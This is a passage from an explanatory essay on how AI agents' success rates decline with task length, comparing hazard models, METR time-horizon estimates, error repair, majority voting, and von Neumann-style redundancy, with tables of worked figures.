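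Mixing tasks of unequal difficulty slows the average decline, as in the earlier example of an agent with high reliability on half its tasks and low reliability on the rest. It can even hide a hazard that rises within every task. Suppose three kinds of task are equally common, and the hazard within each kind grows steadily with time (k = 2). Success falls to 37% at 10 minutes for hard tasks, 100 minutes for medium tasks and 1,000 minutes for easy tasks.

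| Human time | Hard kind | Medium kind | Easy kind | Average | Constant hazard, matched at 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 99% | 100% | 79% | 92% |
| 80 minutes | 0% | 53% | 99% | 51% | 51% |
| 320 minutes | 0% | 0% | 90% | 30% | 7% |
| 640 minutes | 0% | 0% | 66% | 22% | 0.4% |

Judged by the averages alone, the hazard appears to fall, because the average is below the constant-hazard curve on short tasks and far above it on long ones.

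Zhao proves a general version of this. If a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 fits an agent's results across tasks, the k within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number, given the right spread of difficulty. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fit across tasks gave a k of only 0.53. Hamilton's results therefore can't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, but the later revision treats the low k as describing how the hazard changes during a task.

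The time a task takes a person also differs from the number of steps an agent needs. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A person's time includes looking things up that a model may already know, and a model can often write in one go what a person would build up gradually. Suppose the number of steps an agent needs grows as human time to the power 0.6, so that a task ten times as long for a person takes about four times as many steps. If every step is equally reliable, success plotted against human time is exactly a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The product rule can then hold for steps but appear to fail for human time.

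### Using repeated attempts to separate the two

Repeated attempts at the same task give evidence of whether tasks of the same length are equally hard, which a single success curve does not. Zhao's test uses the chance that two attempts at a task both succeed. For tasks of the same length with an average success rate of 50%, that chance is 25% if the tasks are all equally hard, and 50% if the agent always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest.

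The result's position between these extremes depends on how much the hazard rises or falls within a task. Two attempts at a one-hour task carry twice the total risk of one. If the hazard is constant, a single attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind carries that same total risk, so its chance of success should equal the chance that both one-hour attempts succeed. If the hazard rises, a task less than twice as long carries twice the risk. In general, the chance of two successes at length t equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. For a curve like METR's with β = 0.8, two attempts at the 50% horizon should both succeed 36% of the time if k = 1 and 43% of the time if k = 2.

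METR's description of GPT-5 is closer to the second figure. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had success rates spread evenly around 50%, two attempts at the same task would both succeed a little over 40% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across METR's data, all attempts by the same model at the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. A statistical model that uses only human completion time and treats attempts as independent predicts about 60%.

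Zhao's full analysis gives some support to the idea that the hazard rises during a task. The table shows how many of the leading models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes) had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1.

| Attempts and tasks included | Original METR data | Expanded METR data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of attempts | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
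| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

If a server fault ruins several attempts at once, their outcomes agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which looks like a rising hazard. The separate batches guard against this error. But the last row shows a serious weakness: the result for the expanded data disappears when the analysis uses only the tasks that people completed under timed conditions.

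No interval in the main analyses showed k below 1, so the repeated attempts provide no evidence that hazard falls within a task. However, the test assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. A k above 1 could mean that longer tasks are disproportionately harder for agents, rather than that agents become less reliable as they work. Zhao suggests settling this by testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each.

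### How quickly success on a fixed task rises

A low k also slows the rise in success as models improve. Each doubling of the 50% horizon divides the expected number of errors on a fixed task by 2^k, which is 2 when k = 1 but only about 1.5 when k = 0.6. Raising success from 10% to 90% requires dividing expected errors by 22, so the horizon has to grow 22-fold when k = 1 and 171-fold when k = 0.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, this takes about 16 months when k = 1, 27 months when k = 0.6, and three years with the k of 0.44 from OpenAI's October figures.

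These longer periods describe averages over many tasks. If k is low because tasks differ, each task can still go from near-certain failure to near-certain success quickly, but at a different time from other tasks. Zhao's median estimate for leading models in the expanded data corresponds to a k of about 1.9 within tasks. At that value, if progress lengthens horizons by the same factor for every kind of task, the success rate on a single task would rise from 10% to 90% in about eight months.

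A company that uses an agent for one kind of job could therefore see a sharp threshold while benchmark averages rise gradually. GPT-5's results are consistent with this, since it completed most tasks near its 50% horizon either on every attempt or on none.

### Horizons at 80% and 99% success

Most of this evidence is about success rates near 50%, where the curves are easiest to measure, but even there the uncertainty is large. METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

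Estimates of task length at higher success rates depend more on the choice of curve. The next table extends three curves that pass through GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The last two also match its reported 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 18-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.67 | 25 minutes | 8 minutes | 14 seconds | 6% |
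| METR's logistic, β = 0.81 | 25 minutes | 9 minutes | 29 seconds | 16% |

The gap can be much wider when researchers fit the curves to all the data. In one of Ord's examples, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The logistic fitted Hamilton's data slightly better, but Ord slightly favoured the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Barry tested how well various curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and the logistic did about equally well, and a logistic with the same slope for every model did best.

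Kwa warns that METR's 80% horizons are not independent measurements. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. To measure 99% horizons, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

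In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argued that the published 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Tasks of the same length differed greatly in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hardest ones lowered the average.

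METR staff replied that their curve already reflects these differences because they fit it to the results of all tasks, easy and hard. Moss agreed that METR's figures did not describe tasks of average difficulty, but did not accept that they were equivalent to figures for random tasks. Barry had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. Barry thought the difference might come from tasks whose human times were only estimates, because errors in those times make tasks of the same length look more varied than they are.

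In the expanded task set that METR (2026) released in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so most of those tasks' lengths are expert guesses. Barry estimates that 80% of such guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however this uncertainty was treated, but that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace of progress is therefore better established than any model's time horizon.

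Equal increases in horizon may not represent equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to replace METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve predicted results on left-out tasks better than the line did, and it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took a person half an hour were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, an agent with 95% success at two minutes would have only 46% at 30 minutes.

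A small improvement can therefore carry a model's horizon across this whole range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that crosses the flat stretch would seem to have passed a threshold, even though only its horizon changed abruptly. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be other flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than those in METR's data, where a steady rise in ability could again look like a sudden jump or a stall.

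## How error correction changes the threshold

The product rule assumes that errors are never corrected. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a well-known argument that makes the same assumption. He argued that models which write one token after another cannot be relied on for long answers. If e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the tree of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. LeCun wrote that training could make e smaller but could not eliminate the problem. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he still said in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed".

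### Whether errors are final

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and examines its three assumptions: every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and the language model never recovers from one. Miranda suggests an alternative model with two states, on track and off track, in which an off-track agent has some chance of getting back on track at every step. Miranda proposes testing which model better describes systems that pair a language model with a strict checker, such as the proof checker for the language Lean, but reports no results.

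The two models make very different predictions for long tasks. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of going off track and, once off track, a 10% chance of returning. It will be on track about 91% of the time, whether it has taken 100 steps or a million. Under LeCun's formula, its chance of success is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

This difference depends on whether the agent can recover from errors. If errors are final, the chance of success still falls toward zero as the number of steps grows, provided the risk per step stays above some minimum. This holds even if error rates vary or errors depend on each other. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that the formula is a loose bound without this assumption.

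Replies about recovery weaken the argument more. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a program around the model could check for errors, backtrack and try a different action. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* adds that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong answer it has written, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal analysis of how success decays with length, excludes this possibility by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

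LeCun's definition of e can accommodate these replies. If a model can still correct a slip, it can still reach a correct answer, so the slip has not taken it outside the tree of correct answers. The formula then counts only errors that nobody repairs. The formula is hard to dispute for those errors, but it no longer shows that long answers must fail in practice, because repair could make such errors very rare.

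### Repairing a share of errors

Suppose that some process catches and repairs a share r of all errors before they ruin the task. The process could be the agent's own second look, a test program or another model. The effective error rate per step is then

(1 − p)(1 − r)

For an agent with a per-step reliability of 95%, this lengthens the 50% horizon as follows.

| Share of errors repaired | Effective error rate | Steps at 50% success |
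|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 27 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1,386 |

For an agent with 95% per-step reliability, repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as raising that reliability to 99.5%. With the exponent of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, achieving the same gain through training would take about 160 times the compute. Because these repairs divide the error rate by ten for weak and strong models alike, they shift the success curve without making it steeper, as shortening the task does.

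The curve gets steeper if better models also repair a larger share of their errors. If a hundredfold increase in compute cuts both the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired by a factor of ten, the rate of unrepaired errors falls a hundredfold. Going from 10% to 90% success then takes 22 times the compute, compared with 480 times if only the error rate improves.

Correction can also introduce errors. If it wrongly changes a share f of the correct steps, it adds p × f errors per step, and it helps only if this is less than the (1 − p) × r errors it removes. With r at 90%, f must stay below 4.7% for an agent that is 95% reliable, and below 0.9% for one that is 99% reliable. More reliable agents therefore need more accurate checkers. This may be why rechecking did so little for the Qwen3 thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

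### How often agents undo their own mistakes

For *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 runs of agents working on websites and in desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents made 1,403 errors and undid 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one web run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent recovered without any clear sign that it had noticed the error.

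A repair rate of 52% roughly doubles an agent's horizon. The repair rate was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, but different models did the two kinds of task, so the gap may not come from the tasks.

The desktop results give some support to the idea that better agents repair more of their errors. The model with the most errors, apparently Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 1.9 per run and undid 46% of them. A newer model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1.0 per run and undid 66%. The older model therefore made 1.9 times as many errors as the newer one, and left 3.1 times as many unrepaired. This pattern would make success rise more steeply than compounding alone allows. The evidence is thin, though, because the results cover only three models, and the third made the fewest errors (0.8 per run) but undid 61% of them, a slightly smaller share than the second.

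Duan and colleagues also report that undoing one error can help an agent undo later errors of the same type. In such cases, an agent's history makes it more reliable, which is the opposite of self-conditioning.

### Voting and the threshold at one half

A scaffold can also correct errors before the agent acts. It samples the model several times for the same step and uses an answer only once it is k votes ahead of every other. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* analyses a pessimistic case in which each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to the same wrong answer. The analysis assumes that the votes are independent.

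Any sequence of votes that elects the right answer contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes produces a sequence that elects the wrong answer, and its probability is that of the original multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance that the step succeeds is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

| Chance that one answer is right | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
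| 40% | 23% | 1.7% | under 0.01% |
| 49% | 47% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 51% | 53% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 77% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |

Majority voting has a true threshold at one half. More votes help a model that is right more than half the time and hurt one that is right less than half the time, and the change at one half becomes more abrupt as k grows. The product rule has no such threshold, because slightly better steps give slightly better results at every level of reliability.

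Above the threshold, task length hardly matters. On a task of 1,048,575 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has practically no chance of success without voting. With k = 3 it succeeds about 34% of the time, and with k = 4 about 99%. Making the task a hundred times longer requires raising k by only about one.

The threshold is less sharp in practice because the average number of votes per step, about k/(2p − 1), grows quickly as p approaches one half.

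| Chance that one answer is right | k needed for 90% success on 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 403 | about 20,000 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |

Few people would pay for 20,000 votes per step, so with a limited budget the practical threshold is well above one half. The threshold can also be lower than one half if the model's wrong answers differ from each other. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time and otherwise gives many different wrong answers still produces the right answer more often than any other.

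Voting also weakens the case for a cap on training compute. Models that the cap kept at a 1% error rate could still complete a million steps, using about four calls per step, if their errors were independent and someone had divided the work into steps. The cap would still limit how hard each step could be, but not how many steps the models could complete.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

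John von Neumann studied the same problem in electronic circuits and nerve cells in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). As Gacs (1989) explains in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, von Neumann showed how to replace a circuit of N perfect components with one of roughly N log N components that very probably computes the same result, even though each component has a constant chance of failing. Restoring units in the design receive many copies of a signal and suppress the minority. Voting by language models scales similarly, since the number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

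In these circuits, the parts that correct errors can fail too, which makes the threshold stricter. Suppose a component takes the majority of three independent copies of a signal, each wrong with probability η, and then outputs the opposite of what it should with probability ε. Its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is 0.5%, repeated rounds of voting reduce an initial error rate of 10% to 3.3%, then 0.8%, then about 0.5%. If ε is 20%, the error rate climbs towards 50%, where the output carries no information. The threshold between these outcomes is ε = 1/6. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings, because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

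When answers are easy to compare, an ordinary program can count an agent's votes without error, so the threshold stays at one half. But if another language model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, or whether a piece of work is correct, its mistakes raise the threshold.

### A million steps without an error

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, mostly at Cognizant's AI Lab, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returned one move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passed both to the next call. No call saw the rest of the history, which left little opportunity for self-conditioning.

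The scaffold collected votes until one answer led by three votes. It discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that such responses were often confused. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

In an earlier trial on a sample of steps, GPT-4.1 mini made errors on 0.22% of them. At that rate, a run without voting would contain about 2,300 errors, with a 50% chance of the first coming within 315 steps. The formula for voting with k = 3 gives a 99% chance of finishing without an error, so the result matches the theory.

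Meyerson and colleagues also estimated what it would cost other models to reach a 95% chance of success.

| Model | Errors per step | k needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none | cannot succeed |

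GPT-4.1 nano gets more than a third of the steps wrong, but by this estimate it would still complete a million steps with enough votes. The cheapest option makes 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1 mini. Llama 3.2 3B got every sampled step wrong, and voting can't help a model that never produces the right answer. The only sharp boundary among these models is between those that usually get a step right and the one that never did.

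The success depended on a known plan, a strategy with two simple rules that the researchers supplied. Every step had exactly one right answer, and each call needed only the current position. Cognizant's own announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), calls it "flawless execution of a known plan". Most agents' work doesn't come divided into steps like these, and dividing it may be the hardest part.

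Voting on larger pieces of work is much less efficient. If each call handles m steps, it gets them all right with probability p^m, and wrong answers are useless as votes. At 99% reliability, the wasted calls make the process about 2.7 times as expensive with 100 steps per call and about 23,000 times as expensive with 1,000. In a small experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents decide how to break up multiplication problems and vote on each decision. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. So agents can sometimes find the steps themselves, though long multiplication is easy to break into steps.

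### Errors that the votes share

Voting removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and a tenth of those errors are on steps it always gets wrong. Voting can't bring the error rate below 0.1%, so the 50% horizon can't exceed about 693 steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* uses this distinction to explain why combining several answers helps with reasoning but not with recalling facts. Gaps in a model's knowledge tend to produce similar errors in every sample.

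Even the Hanoi run had mildly correlated errors. One step took 18 votes to settle because the model often mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, so different wrong responses arrived at the same illegal move. Across the whole run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding long and badly formatted responses reduced the number of such cases.

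In Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's errors on the hard moves were consistent, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer. Making each move in a separate call failed beyond 11 pieces per side (143 moves). They reached 13 pieces (195 moves) by having the model work out eight moves at a time whenever its votes disagreed. A wrong move then often led to a contradiction that the model could detect and correct. They also suggest combining different models, because the hard moves differed from model to model.

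With voting, the hardest step matters far more than the number of steps. If a task has 49 steps at 99.9% reliability and one at 45%, an agent completes it 43% of the time without voting. Voting on every step makes the 49 easy steps almost perfect but lowers the task's success rate to 35% with k = 3 and to 12% with k = 10.

Voting also improved results only marginally on Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. They had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn many times without written reasoning, using about as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would, and took the most common answer. The results fell far short of those from a chain of thought. The researchers had considered that larger models might be more reliable because errors average out across redundant internal circuits, but combining the smaller model's outputs did not match a larger model. One likely reason is that all the votes in a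 turn were based on the same conversation, including any earlier mistakes.

### When a mistake costs progress

Many mistakes undo some of the agent's progress without ruining the task. In the simplest case, called a random walk, each right step brings the agent one step closer to the goal and each wrong step takes it one step back. If the agent starts N steps from the goal and gives up once it has fallen N steps behind its starting point, its chance of success follows the voting formula with N in place of k.

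| Steps to the goal | Reliability for 10% success | Reliability for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 49.95% | 50.05% |

With error correction, longer tasks have a sharper threshold, even when success is plotted against training compute. On a 100-step task, the error rate has to fall by only about 2% to raise success from 10% to 90%, compared with 22-fold under the product rule. With an exponent of 0.454, the 2% reduction takes about 5% more compute, while the 22-fold reduction takes about 900 times as much.

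An agent near the threshold needs many steps to finish a task. At 51% reliability, it takes 50 steps on average to make one step of net progress. A limit on the number of steps therefore raises the threshold. If the agent can take at most ten times the minimum number of steps, it needs a reliability of about 55%.

Most real mistakes probably cost more than one step. If each wrong step destroys d steps' worth of progress, the agent moves forward on average only if p is greater than d(1 − p), which means

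p > d / (d + 1)

The threshold is 90% if a mistake sets the agent back nine steps and about 97% if it sets the agent back 30. With a 30-step setback, an agent with 95% reliability loses about half a step of progress per step on average, while one with 99% reliability gains about 0.7. The agent with 95% reliability almost never finishes a long task, while the one with 99% nearly always does if it has enough time. A real threshold can therefore appear at reliabilities where the product rule would predict only a gradual rise with compute.

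Mistakes take more work to fix when they are discovered late. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through, and its effects became visible after another two-thirds of the run. An agent that notices a fault only at that point may have to redo most of its work. The sample contains only failures, so the delay may be shorter in runs where the agent recovers.

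### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent can't repair some errors, however much work it redoes. The product rule still applies to these permanent errors. If 1% of steps go wrong and one in twenty of those errors is permanent, the 50% horizon can't exceed about 1,400 steps, even if the agent repairs all the other errors immediately.

Returning an agent to an earlier saved state is often not enough either. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also warn that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. Voting before a payment avoids this risk because no money has moved yet, but it won't stop a wrong payment that most votes support.
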